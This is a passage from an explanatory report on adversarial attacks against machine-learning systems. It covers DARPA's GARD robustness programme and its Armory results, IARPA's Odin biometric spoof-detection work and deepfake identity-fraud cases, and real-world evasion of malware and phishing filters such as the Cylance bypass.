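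GARD was a modest programme by DARPA's standards. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $6.1 million for fiscal 2019 and a request for $17.2 million for 2020, about 8% of that year's request for mathematics and computer science. The Pentagon requested $10 million for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. If GARD received the 2020 amount in each year from 2021 to 2023, its total budget was about $85 million. By comparison, DARPA says it has invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018 through its AI Next campaign.

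### Training on attacked images

The defence that DARPA chose as its yardstick was adversarial training, in the form developed by Mądry and colleagues. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on normal images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst versions of those images that an attacker could make. With w for the weights and the other symbols as before, the problem is:

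minimise over w: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over |dᵢ| ≤ e of L(w, x + d, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the engineer's. In practice the computer alternates between them:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each image with projected gradient descent.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them, using the original correct labels.
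4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the new weights from scratch.

Recomputing the adversarial examples during training matters because the model's weights keep changing. Examples computed only at the start would soon be out of date, and the model could learn to recognise those particular images without becoming any harder to fool.

A linear model can illustrate what this training changes. Suppose models A and B each add up 1,000 weighted inputs and classify an image correctly, A by a margin of 2.0 and B by 1.0. The average absolute weight is 0.3 in A and 0.05 in B. An attacker who can change every input by 0.01 can reduce A's margin by 0.01 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 3.0, which is enough to make it misclassify the image. The same attack reduces B's margin by only 0.5, so B still classifies the image correctly. Ordinary training selects for A, which has the lower loss on the clean image, while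 adversarial training selects for B.

The example also suggests why robustness reduces accuracy. Model B does not use evidence that is helpful on clean images, because an attacker could manipulate it. The most robust CIFAR-10 network built by Mądry and colleagues, which kept 46% accuracy under attack, classified about 87% of clean images correctly. An ordinary network of the same design classified about 95% correctly, but its accuracy under attack was close to zero.

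Training is also slow. If the attack takes seven steps, each batch needs seven passes through the network to attack the images and an eighth to adjust the weights, so training takes roughly eight times as long. DARPA listed this as a weakness in 2019, but it was more worried that the defence works only against the kind of change used in training. A network trained to withstand faint changes to every pixel has not been trained on stickers, which change a few pixels a great deal.

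Adversarial training has improved since then, mainly through larger networks and extra training pictures made by image generators. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory raised the record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 to about 74%, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. On ImageNet's larger photographs, the best networks at that time were about 60% accurate against changes half that size.

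The CIFAR-10 record of 74% accuracy under attack is a partial success by GARD's measure. An ordinary network scores about 95% on clean images and almost nothing under attack, so the record restores nearly 0.78 of the lost accuracy. That is better than DARPA's target for the second phase, but the final target of 0.95 would require about 90% accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that further scaling would level off near 90%, and people scored about the same on the altered images, apparently because some of the changes had destroyed the evidence for the correct label. The final target was therefore about as high as any classifier could reach on this test.

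### A guaranteed radius

Adversarial training works well against the attacks people have tried, but it cannot rule out a better one. Randomised smoothing guarantees that no attack can succeed by making only small changes to the input. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the formula for this guarantee in 2019, before GARD's teams started work.

The method wraps an ordinary classifier in a vote. The computer makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change to the original image can alter the answer if its length is less than:

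radius = (s/2) · (Z(pA) − Z(pB))

Z is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Z(0.9) is about 1.28, the point on a standard bell curve with 90% of the area to its left. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1.

With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the formula gives a radius of 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. This is because the noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and 90% of the cloud lies in the region that the classifier labels A. The attacker can move the centre of the cloud but cannot control the noise. The most efficient move is straight towards a flat boundary between A and B. A shift of length r in that direction lowers Z(pA) by r/s and raises Z(pB) by the same amount, so the two are equal when r reaches the radius. In this example both probabilities are then 0.5, and a slightly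 larger shift could change the vote.

Nobody knows pA exactly, so the computer estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If all the noisy copies get the same label, s = 0.5, and the engineer accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk that the certificate is wrong, a sample of 1,000 copies gives a radius of about 1.2. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computing and raises the radius only to about 1.9. Even 1,000 copies per video frame would be a heavy load for the computer in a car.

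Stronger noise would allow a larger radius, but the classifier would make more mistakes because it has to recognise objects through the noise. Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 49% of ImageNet photographs with a guarantee against every change shorter than 0.5. Such a guarantee is remarkable for a large neural network because it covers even attacks nobody has invented yet, but it falls far short of a usable safety guarantee for a road vehicle.

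The main difficulty is the unit of length. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each colour value by 0.0017, which is less than half of one brightness level. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and shifts each colour value there by half the brightness range would make a change of length about 43, nearly 70 times the guaranteed radius.

A different kind of vote can give guarantees against patches. In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, at the University of Maryland, had a classifier label an image many times, each time from a single narrow strip. An image 32 pixels wide has 32 overlapping strips if they wrap around the edge. If each strip is 4 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 8 of them. Suppose the vote is 25 to 7 for "stop sign". Even if the patch switches 8 of those 25 votes, "stop sign" still wins 17 to 15.

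Levine and Feizi could guarantee the correct answer for about 58% of CIFAR-10 images against any patch of 5 by 5 pixels (about 2.4% of the image), wherever it was placed. Accuracy without an attack was only about 84%, because a strip contains much less information than a whole picture. This guarantee is much closer to the problem of stickers on signs, but it covers only a limited patch size and a classifier of single images, not a detector that has to find the sign in a street or a car that combines many frames.

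### Why published defences kept failing

Most defences come without a proof that they work. Their inventors attack them, find that the attacks fail, and publish the results. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to the attacker. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

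JPEG compression shows how this can happen. It rounds off small differences in an image, which may remove an attacker's faint changes. Rounding also keeps the result constant over small ranges of pixel values, so the gradient there is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. The attack fails, and the defence appears to work even though harmful changes still exist.

An attacker who knows about the compression can get round the problem. The program compresses the image as usual when it computes the model's answer, but computes the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. This is slightly wrong, but usually close enough to guide the attack.

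Many researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but defences tested this way could still be broken. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry got round all 13 defences they had chosen from leading machine-learning conferences, most of which their inventors had already tested with some form of adaptive attack. One defence used a component whose output jumped abruptly, so the gradient at any point gave little information about the output a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the model's behaviour over many nearby points to find a useful direction in which to change the input.

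The team tailored each attack in their paper to its target. They worked out what the defence relied on, then found a loss function that an optimiser could minimise to get past it. This work is difficult to automate, which is why a fixed library of published attacks can make a weak defence look strong. Inventors also have less reason than a rival to keep looking for flaws in their own work, and they have to rule out every possible change to the input, while an attacker needs only one that works.

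Google's main contribution to GARD's public tools was the Self-Study repository, which addresses this problem. It contains what DARPA (2021) calls "test dummies", defences that resemble common published ideas but have known faults. Researchers practise breaking them before they test their own. This is probably more useful than adding another dozen attacks to a library, because it teaches researchers to be suspicious when an attack fails.

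### Armory, ART and APRICOT

DARPA released GARD's tools to the public in December 2021. The largest is Armory, a testing platform from Two Six Technologies. A user chooses a scenario, a model, an attack and a defence, and Armory runs the combination and reports the scores. Another laboratory can then repeat the test or change one part of it. Draper said Armory was for people who have to test AI systems, including systems their organisation has bought.

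Armory takes most of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, a software library. ART contains both attacks and defences, covering evasion, data poisoning and model theft. IBM started it before GARD, and DARPA paid to extend it. Draper hoped developers would adopt ART as a common interface, so that when someone found a better defence, everyone could install it quickly.

MITRE's researchers created the APRICOT dataset to study how adversarial patches work in the physical world, not just in digital images. They printed patches designed to make detectors report objects that were not there, put them in public places and took more than 1,000 photographs from different distances and angles and in different light. Some patches worked in these uncontrolled conditions, occasionally even against a detector they were not designed for. Other teams can use the photographs to test defences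 against real patches without printing and photographing their own, but the patches are fixed and cannot be adapted to a defence.

Draper defended publishing attack software by arguing that cryptography had improved because its researchers let everyone try to break their systems. Most of the attacks in ART were already public. Draper also argued that protecting military systems alone would not be enough, because an enemy could paralyse a city by making its privately owned self-driving cars crash.

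### What Armory measured

Armory's developers published baseline results for GARD's teams to beat, obtained with existing defences on scenes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The results therefore do not show the best that GARD achieved, but they show how hard the task was and how much a defence's apparent value depends on the choice of attack.

In one test, a model had to follow a single object through a video by drawing a box around it in each frame. The score was the area shared by the model's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two covered. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the model's box is 50 pixels too far right, they share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, for a score of 0.33.

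Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* reports an average overlap of 0.52 on 20 unaltered test videos and 0.15 when an attacker added a patch. The baseline defence raised the score under attack to 0.17 but lowered the score on unaltered videos to 0.45. On a separate set of 20 videos used during development, it raised the unaltered score from 0.55 to 0.57 and the attacked score from 0.14 to 0.19. With so few videos, differences of a few hundredths may be chance, but the drop caused by the attack is far too large to be explained that way.

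By DARPA's formula, the defence restored (0.17 − 0.15) / (0.52 − 0.15), or about 5% of the loss on the test videos. The final target for video required a new defence to restore 100 times as much as the existing one. That was impossible on this test, where even a perfect defence would have restored only about 18 times as much. DARPA had set the target in 2019, before this test existed.

In the object-detection tests, the patch attack called Adversarial Patch was stronger than another, Robust DPatch. The detector has to find and name everything in a street scene, and its score, mean average precision, rises when it finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. In Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, Robust DPatch lowered the score of a detector with an ordinary colour camera from 0.79 to 0.72 on 20 test images. Adversarial Patch lowered it to 0.38 and raised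 the average number of false objects from about 4 per image to more than 42. On 15 test images taken from above, Adversarial Patch lowered the score from 0.60 to 0.04.

The table gives the results of the Armory tests that included a defence. The last column shows the share of the loss that the defence recovered, calculated with DARPA's formula.

| Task and attack | Sample | Clean, undefended | Attacked, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, defended | Share restored |
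|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking one object, patch | 20 test videos | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Tracking several objects, Robust DPatch | 20 development videos | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 | None; the score fell |
| Street detection, colour camera, Robust DPatch | 20 test images | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.64 | None; the score fell |
| Street detection, colour and depth, Robust DPatch | 20 test images | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 89% |
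| Street detection, colour and depth, Adversarial Patch | 20 test images | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 18% |

The last two rows show that testing a defence only against a weak attack can make it look much better than it is. The detector had both a colour camera and a depth sensor. Against Robust DPatch, the weaker attack, the defence restored 89% of the loss, close to DARPA's final target. Against Adversarial Patch, it restored 18%.

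For the colour camera, the defence removed some accuracy on clean images and gave no protection, so the defended detector scored 0.64 under attack and the undefended one 0.72. The same thing happened in Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, which cover the tracking of several objects at once. The defended tracker scored 0.42 on clean video, lower than the undefended tracker scored under attack. An operator who expected only this weaker attack would have done better without the defence.

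Armory has no result for the stronger patch against the defended colour camera, which is the result a buyer would most want to see. The defence was JPEG compression, and the attack could not compute a gradient all the way through Armory's version of it. This limitation is disclosed, but the same obstacle had misled the inventors of earlier defences, and the workaround had been public since 2018.

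### The handover and the word "guaranteeing"

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, announced that some of GARD's tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That office, founded in 2022, helps the rest of the Defense Department adopt AI. DefenseScoop reported that Turek, speaking at an online event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and physical attacks, such as a sticker that makes software mistake a tank for a school bus.

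The "state of the art" claim may be true in the limited sense that GARD's teams beat earlier defences on some tests, but that is a low bar when an existing defence can restore only 5% of the loss. DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, lists Armory, ART, APRICOT and Google's practice defences as the results available to researchers. All four are mainly for training people or for testing, although ART also includes defences that developers can install.

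In the interview with the Open Source Initiative, the year before the programme ended, Draper said that no single defence would be "perfect forever" and that practice was ahead of theory. Draper envied cryptographers, who can say how much security a longer key provides. The radius from randomised smoothing is the nearest equivalent, since it also quantifies the protection. However, each extra bit in a well-designed key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every possibility, and adds very little work for the user. A larger radius reduces accuracy and still does not protect against an attacker who uses a sticker.

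The software has outlasted its funding and fared better than most research code. By the time of Draper's interview, ART had "graduated" at the Linux Foundation's AI arm, a status for projects with many active users and contributors. IBM planned to continue work on ART after 2024, and Two Six Technologies planned to do the same with Armory. IBM has since built an extension of ART, called HEART, for the Pentagon's own AI testing software.

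It is less clear whether these tools have made any military system harder to fool. GARD had deliberately avoided military data, so the new owners had to adapt everything to their own sensors and models. Turek said the tools could be "customized for DOD use cases", which left most of that work to the Pentagon. A test on 20 simulated videos can show an officer that a model is fragile, but finding out whether an opponent could exploit that weakness in the field requires attacking the complete system. DARPA later started another programme, SABER, to do that.

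## Fake faces and fingerprints: IARPA's Odin programme

Odin was an IARPA research programme to detect fake faces, fingerprints and irises shown to biometric sensors. It ran from 2016 to 2021 and overlapped with GARD, but it dealt with older deceptions that need no computed pattern, such as masks, printed photographs, replayed videos and moulded fingers. Detectors now catch many of these fakes reliably, though mostly the kinds in their training data. However, many banks check identity through customers' own phones, where a fraudster can bypass the camera and feed synthetic video straight to the software.

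### A right answer about a false object

The biometrics industry calls this form of spoofing a presentation attack, because the attacker presents something to the sensor. Unlike an adversarial example, it can succeed without causing the model to make a mistake. A face matcher turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. If an attacker shows it a stolen photograph and it identifies the person pictured, it is working as designed.

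A more accurate matcher therefore doesn't solve the problem, and could make it worse by recognising the victim in a poorer photograph. Designers instead add a spoof detector, a separate model that classifies a face as real or fake, regardless of whose it is. Active detectors require the user to blink or turn their head. Passive detectors work from an ordinary image or video.

Some attackers want to pass for a particular person. Others only want to avoid being recognised, for example by being matched to a watchlist, and can use any face but their own. NIST calls this second aim "evasion" in its biometric tests, but "concealment" avoids confusion with evasion attacks in general. *IARPA Launches "Odin" Program to Harden Biometric Technology Against Attacks* (2017), the announcement from IARPA's parent office, ODNI, treated concealment as a main concern and warned that spoofs could hide "persons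 of interest".

### Missed attacks and false alarms

An international standard defines two error rates for spoof detectors. The missed-attack rate, formally the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The false-alarm rate, formally the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), is the share of genuine users that it rejects as attacks. Most detectors produce a suspicion score, and the owner sets the score above which the system rejects a user.

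Suppose an engineer tests a detector on 1,000 genuine selfies and 100 attacks, with these results:

| Reject scores above | Genuine users rejected | False-alarm rate (BPCER) | Attacks accepted | Missed-attack rate (APCER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.5% | 30 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 10% | 2 | 2% |

Honest users far outnumber attackers, so even a low false-alarm rate affects many people. If a bank receives 100,000 applications and 100 are fraudulent, it would turn away 1,998 honest applicants and admit 10 attackers at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would stop 8 more attackers but turn away another 7,992 honest applicants.

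IARPA's public programme page, *Odin*, lists the final target as detecting 97% of attacks on average with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. At the same bank, a detector that met this target would turn away about 200 honest applicants and admit 3 attackers.

### Sensors that look beneath the surface

IARPA issued its call for proposals in June 2016 and announced the programme publicly in October 2017. Odin had two parts. In Thor, teams built detectors, and in Loki, other teams tried to beat them. IARPA issued the Loki call as a classified document, because weaknesses in government systems may be secret.

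The main contractors were Michigan State University, the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), SRI International and HID Global. Identity Week reported that SRI's contract was worth $12.5 million. Crossmatch, a fingerprint company that HID Global later bought, received $5.8 million, according to SecureIDNews' *Biometric presentation attacks target of new National Intelligence program*. Some of the work took place in Europe. ISI's *Biometric Authentication with a Timeless Learner* lists partners including the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland and the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany.

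A good photograph looks like a face in visible light, so several teams used sensors that measure something harder to copy. SRI worked on three-dimensional imaging of how a living body moves. Idiap combined several kinds of camera, as Marcel describes in *BATL* (2017). Another approach used short-wave infrared light, which the water in skin absorbs strongly and many artificial materials do not. IARPA and two German ministries jointly funded *On the Generalisation Capabilities of Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection Methods* (2020), which studied such sensors. Optical coherence tomography shines light into the fingertip and measures reflections from different depths to produce a cross-section of the skin. A thin mould can reproduce the surface ridges but not the layers and sweat ducts below.

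The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and NIST ran the government's tests. Stergios Papadakis of Johns Hopkins gave a presentation on the first three years, which Biometric Update covered in *Substantial improvements to biometric spoof attack detection possible in short term*. The three rounds of testing in 2018 and 2019 used 2,086 fake objects and more than 560,000 trials. The testers used fingers made from various polymers, masks, plastic eyes and patterned contact lenses, and they trained make-up artists to challenge the algorithms. All the methods came from published sources, including hacker sites and YouTube.

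### Attacks missing from the training data

IARPA states on its page that Odin's methods "met or exceeded research goals", but it gives no scores there. It also does not separate results for familiar attacks from results for new ones, although it had asked for detectors that could catch both.

Detectors did very well on familiar kinds of fake. *OCT Fingerprints* (2019) tested a detector on 3,413 scans of real fingers and 357 scans of fakes in eight materials, which Johns Hopkins had collected for Odin. The researchers split the scans into five groups and tested each with a model trained on the other four. In the first two tests, the detector caught 100% and 98.6% of the fakes at Odin's false-alarm limit of 0.2%. But the samples were small. With 683 genuine scans in each test, the limit allowed only one false alarm, so a single unusual finger could have changed the result. The test fakes also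 seem to have come from the same eight materials as the training fakes.

A harder test leaves one kind of attack out of training. *State Of The Art In Open-Set Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), which was not an Odin evaluation, did this for seven kinds of fake iris in turn. The open-source detectors failed to generalise in all seven experiments, even when the missing attack was well known. They had apparently learned the marks of particular fakes, such as the texture of a print, rather than what makes an eye real. *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018), a survey, had already called this an important weakness.

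Odin's teams also tried to model only genuine samples and flag anything unusual. This avoids having to predict every fake, but it can also flag real people who look unusual. Papadakis warned that people who wear make-up without meaning to deceive anyone could still fool a recognition system. A detector that treats all heavy make-up as an attack would turn many of them away.

### Which fakes remain hard

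NIST provides the largest public comparison of face spoof detectors. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks of nine kinds and 21,000 genuine images. All the algorithms were passive and used only ordinary colour images or video. NIST described the kinds of attack that several developers could detect well but withheld the names of the other kinds. The table shows results for impersonation, with each threshold set to reject 1% of genuine images.

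| Attack | Images | Missed by the best algorithm | Missed by the tenth best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or tablet, edges visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| The same images, cropped to hide the edges | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% |

Even the tenth-best figures overstate typical performance, since most of the 82 algorithms did no better. The cropped photographs suggest that some detectors had relied on the edge of the tablet or the hands holding it, which an attacker can easily keep out of view. Public sources describe all of the hard attack types, so developers could have prepared for them.

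Concealment was harder to detect. Only 27 algorithms attempted it, and the best missed 62% of type 4 attacks. A bank that put security first could set a stricter threshold, but to miss only 1% of type 4 attacks, even the best algorithm would have had to reject 19% of genuine users. Simply adding together the scores of four good algorithms beat the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation.

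### Homeland Security's tests on phones

The US Department of Homeland Security tests complete identity checks with paid volunteers at a laboratory in Maryland. In its 2024 round, two of six active systems and two of 15 passive ones stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median system missed 2% of printed photos and screens, while the worst missed 88%. Fewer systems met the security limit against more sophisticated attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Genuine users had more trouble with the active systems, which wrongly rejected 3.5% to 58.6% of them.

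The newest round, in 2025, tested six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that eight passive systems met the department's limit for false alarms, but only one of them, from Paravision, also met the limit for missed attacks. It missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three active systems met the security requirement, and two met the false-alarm requirement.

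Paravision claimed in *Only Passive System to Meet All DHS RIVR PAD Thresholds* (2026) that it had beaten the best active system on both security and user experience. Whether it did depends on which active system counts as best. One stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

The two rounds don't show whether detectors are improving. The limit for false alarms was 3% in 2024 and 5% in 2025, so more systems could pass without getting any better. An active system from the French company Idemia stopped every attack in 2024, but the company's active entry in 2025 missed 3.3%. The attacks may have become harder to detect, or the system may have changed.

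Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, found that laboratory scores can also mislead because a detector's performance depends on the lighting and how the picture is taken. With Homeland Security funding, they took selfies of 634 volunteers on three models of phone and ran them through nine commercial passive detectors, eight of which were already in use. They counted a system as successful if it rejected fewer than 3% of these genuine users on every phone. Seven systems succeeded in office lighting with a member of staff guiding the volunteer, four when an app took the picture automatically, and one in dim light.

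One detector rejected no genuine users in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66% of those with an iPhone 14 and 4% of those with a Samsung Galaxy S22. Failures like this also affect security because, as Howard and colleagues point out, a system's owner may respond to complaints from honest customers by loosening the threshold for everyone, which lets more attacks through even in good light.

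### Synthetic video behind the camera

In an injection attack, the fraudster uses software that imitates a camera to feed an altered picture or video to the identity check, which treats it as a live recording. A spoof detector that looks for screen glare or the edge of a mask may find nothing, because there is no screen or mask in front of a camera. Asking the user to blink is also a weak defence, since face-swapping software can copy the attacker's own blink onto the victim's face in real time. Ngan and colleagues left injection out of NIST's test, so even a perfect score there would be little evidence that a detector can stop these attacks.

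A Dutch court case is some of the best evidence that such attacks work against a deployed system. In June 2026, a court sentenced a 34-year-old man from Amsterdam to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, for opening 47 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. He submitted manipulated selfies and identity documents, according to Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*. Fraudsters then used the accounts to receive money from victims of fake bank-helpdesk calls. Prosecutors said he had "injected" false biometric data, including fake videos (Security.NL, *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*).

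Some of the pictures blended the fraudster's face with the victim's. Every face matcher has to tolerate some difference between pictures of the same person, because people age and change their hair, and a blend can exploit that tolerance. Suppose a matcher treats two faces as the same person when the distance between them is below 1.0, and the two men's faces are 1.6 apart. A blend halfway between them is 0.8 from each, so the matcher, again working as designed, accepts it as either man.

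The bank began its investigation in May 2025 after an internal warning about an account with a woman's passport and a man's selfie. The fraudster had obtained some of the documents by advertising a flat and asking applicants for copies of their IDs, according to DutchNews.nl's report from the hearing, *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). Blik op Nieuws reported in *Man (38) verdacht van oplichting bank blijft langer vastzitten* that police arrested a second suspect, aged 38, in October 2026.

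In Spain, police accuse a man of trying 38 times to pose as 30 different people in live video interviews. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reported that the target was a company that issues digital certificates, which people use to sign legally valid documents. One false certificate could be used in many later frauds. The suspect allegedly used face-swapping software and forged documents, with special lighting to imitate the documents' security features. The software froze for a moment and his own face appeared. The police figure is for attempts, not successes, and no court has yet tested the accusations.

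Official statistics are much vaguer. Interpol found that AI played a part in 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification*. That figure covers all kinds of cybercrime, so it doesn't measure how often synthetic faces get past identity checks.

Security companies publish more specific numbers, but they also sell protection against the attacks they count. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* reports that Group-IB, a firm in Singapore, recorded 8,065 injection attempts against a single financial institution's loan applications between January and August 2025, or about 33 a day. One persistent gang could account for most of them, and the total does not show how many succeeded. Group-IB also found criminals selling deepfake images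 for $10 to $50. In Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof*, another firm, VECERT Analyzer, described a live face-swapping tool that its seller markets for defeating banks' identity checks. The advertisement shows demand for such tools, but sellers of criminal software have reason to exaggerate what it can do.

Defenders are adding checks on where the video comes from, such as tests for virtual cameras, which imitate real ones, or a cryptographic signature from the device. These checks are hard to enforce on a phone the attacker owns. Ngan and colleagues note that software cannot readily tell a virtual camera from a real one on some personal devices. Odin's special sensors avoid part of this problem at a border desk or a secure door, where the operator controls the equipment, but a bank cannot expect customers to have an infrared camera or a fingertip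 scanner at home.

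## Malware and phishing filters: what attackers do in practice

A malware detector decides whether a program is harmful, and a phishing detector decides whether a web page imitates a bank or another company to steal passwords. Criminals lose money when these filters work, so they try to get past them every day. This makes the filters the best public source of evidence on how people attack deployed models. Most recorded attacks are simple and cheap.

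### The Cylance bypass

Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry, sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. On 18 July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, announced a way to make the product classify most malware as harmless. Its researchers took text from the main program file of a popular video game and added it to the end of malicious files, which still worked as before.

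The weakness may have come from an attempt to avoid false alarms. SC Media reported that Cylance had whitelisted certain files from the game. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the researchers found the flaw by studying Cylance's talks and patents, then turning on detailed logging in their copy of the product, which showed the scores behind its decisions. This led them to a second model that could overrule the main one by judging a file harmless.

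A hypothetical filter might add 3 points for every suspicious feature in a file, subtract 1 for every feature typical of harmless software, and block any file that scores more than 5. Malware with four suspicious features and two harmless ones scores 12 − 2 = 10, so the filter blocks it. If the attacker adds text with eight more harmless features, the score falls to 2 and the file passes. A malware author can add a great deal because few people ever look inside a program file, whereas someone altering a photograph has to keep the changes small to avoid notice.

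If the filter ignored harmless features, the attacker could not lower the score by adding anything. But the filter would also block a legitimate backup program with two suspicious features and five harmless ones, because the program would score 6 instead of 1. Customers soon switch off a product that keeps blocking their own software.

Skylight's method worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. In Cylance's own tests, it worked 50% of the time. CERT/CC judged in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning sponsored by the US civilian cybersecurity agency, that an attacker would need little effort at either success rate. A criminal who has the product can also test each file before sending it and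 discard the ones that fail.

Cylance disputed the term "universal bypass". In a blog post quoted in TechBeacon's *When machine learning is hacked*, it accepted that the flaw could produce wrong answers, but only "in limited circumstances". Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing (Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*), so customers had to wait three days after the announcement for an automatic patch.

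The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance called the problem fully fixed. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published trick and make similar ones harder to find, but thought attackers could "almost certainly" still evade the product by manipulating the remaining features. It based this mainly on attacks against face recognition and self-driving cars, which are indirect evidence. It advised customers to use several layers of protection, and developers to test their products with toolkits such as ART, the library that DARPA paid to extend under GARD.

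CERT/CC mentioned no criminal use of the trick. Researchers need data from working filters to find out what criminals do, but security companies seldom share it.

### Phishing pages with altered logos

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses data of this kind. The team consisted of academics and employees of Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm. A cybersecurity company let them examine the logs of its phishing detector, which runs several image classifiers on a screenshot of each page. One is meant to identify the company whose logo appears on the page, for example, and another to detect forms that ask for a password.

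The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. Among pages connected with the 40 most popular targets, it could not confidently classify 9,174 and sent them to human analysts. The researchers reviewed 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to mislead an image classifier. The rest were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo. The table shows the tricks they found, and some pages used more than one.

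| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking of part of the page | 3 |

Many of these tricks stop software from reading the company's name in the logo. Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades. The tricks cost almost nothing and need no knowledge of the model.

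The paper's title goes further than its evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that it is extremely difficult to tell whether an attacker computed a change or made an educated guess. In a 2023 talk on the study, they answered their own question about whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The selection of pages also made computed attacks harder to find. A successful attack could make the detector confident that a page was harmless, and the page would then never reach the analysts. Two researchers inspecting screenshots by eye might also miss faint changes to the pixels. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but it gives much weaker support for concluding that attackers don't use sophisticated ones.

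The altered pages were less successful than the study might suggest. According to MITRE, they deceived the model that compares logos, but other parts of the detector still flagged them as phishing. A page that gets past the whole filter must also fool its visitors. A blurred or missing logo can put them off, although well-made pages can deceive even IT experts.

### What stands between an attacker and the model

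The same paper describes Facebook's four layers of defence against spam. When a spammer tries to post a pornographic picture with a link, the system first checks whether a script is doing the posting, then whether the account is fake or stolen, and then whether it is behaving unusually, for example by posting too fast. Only the last layer examines the picture with the sort of neural network that academics usually attack.

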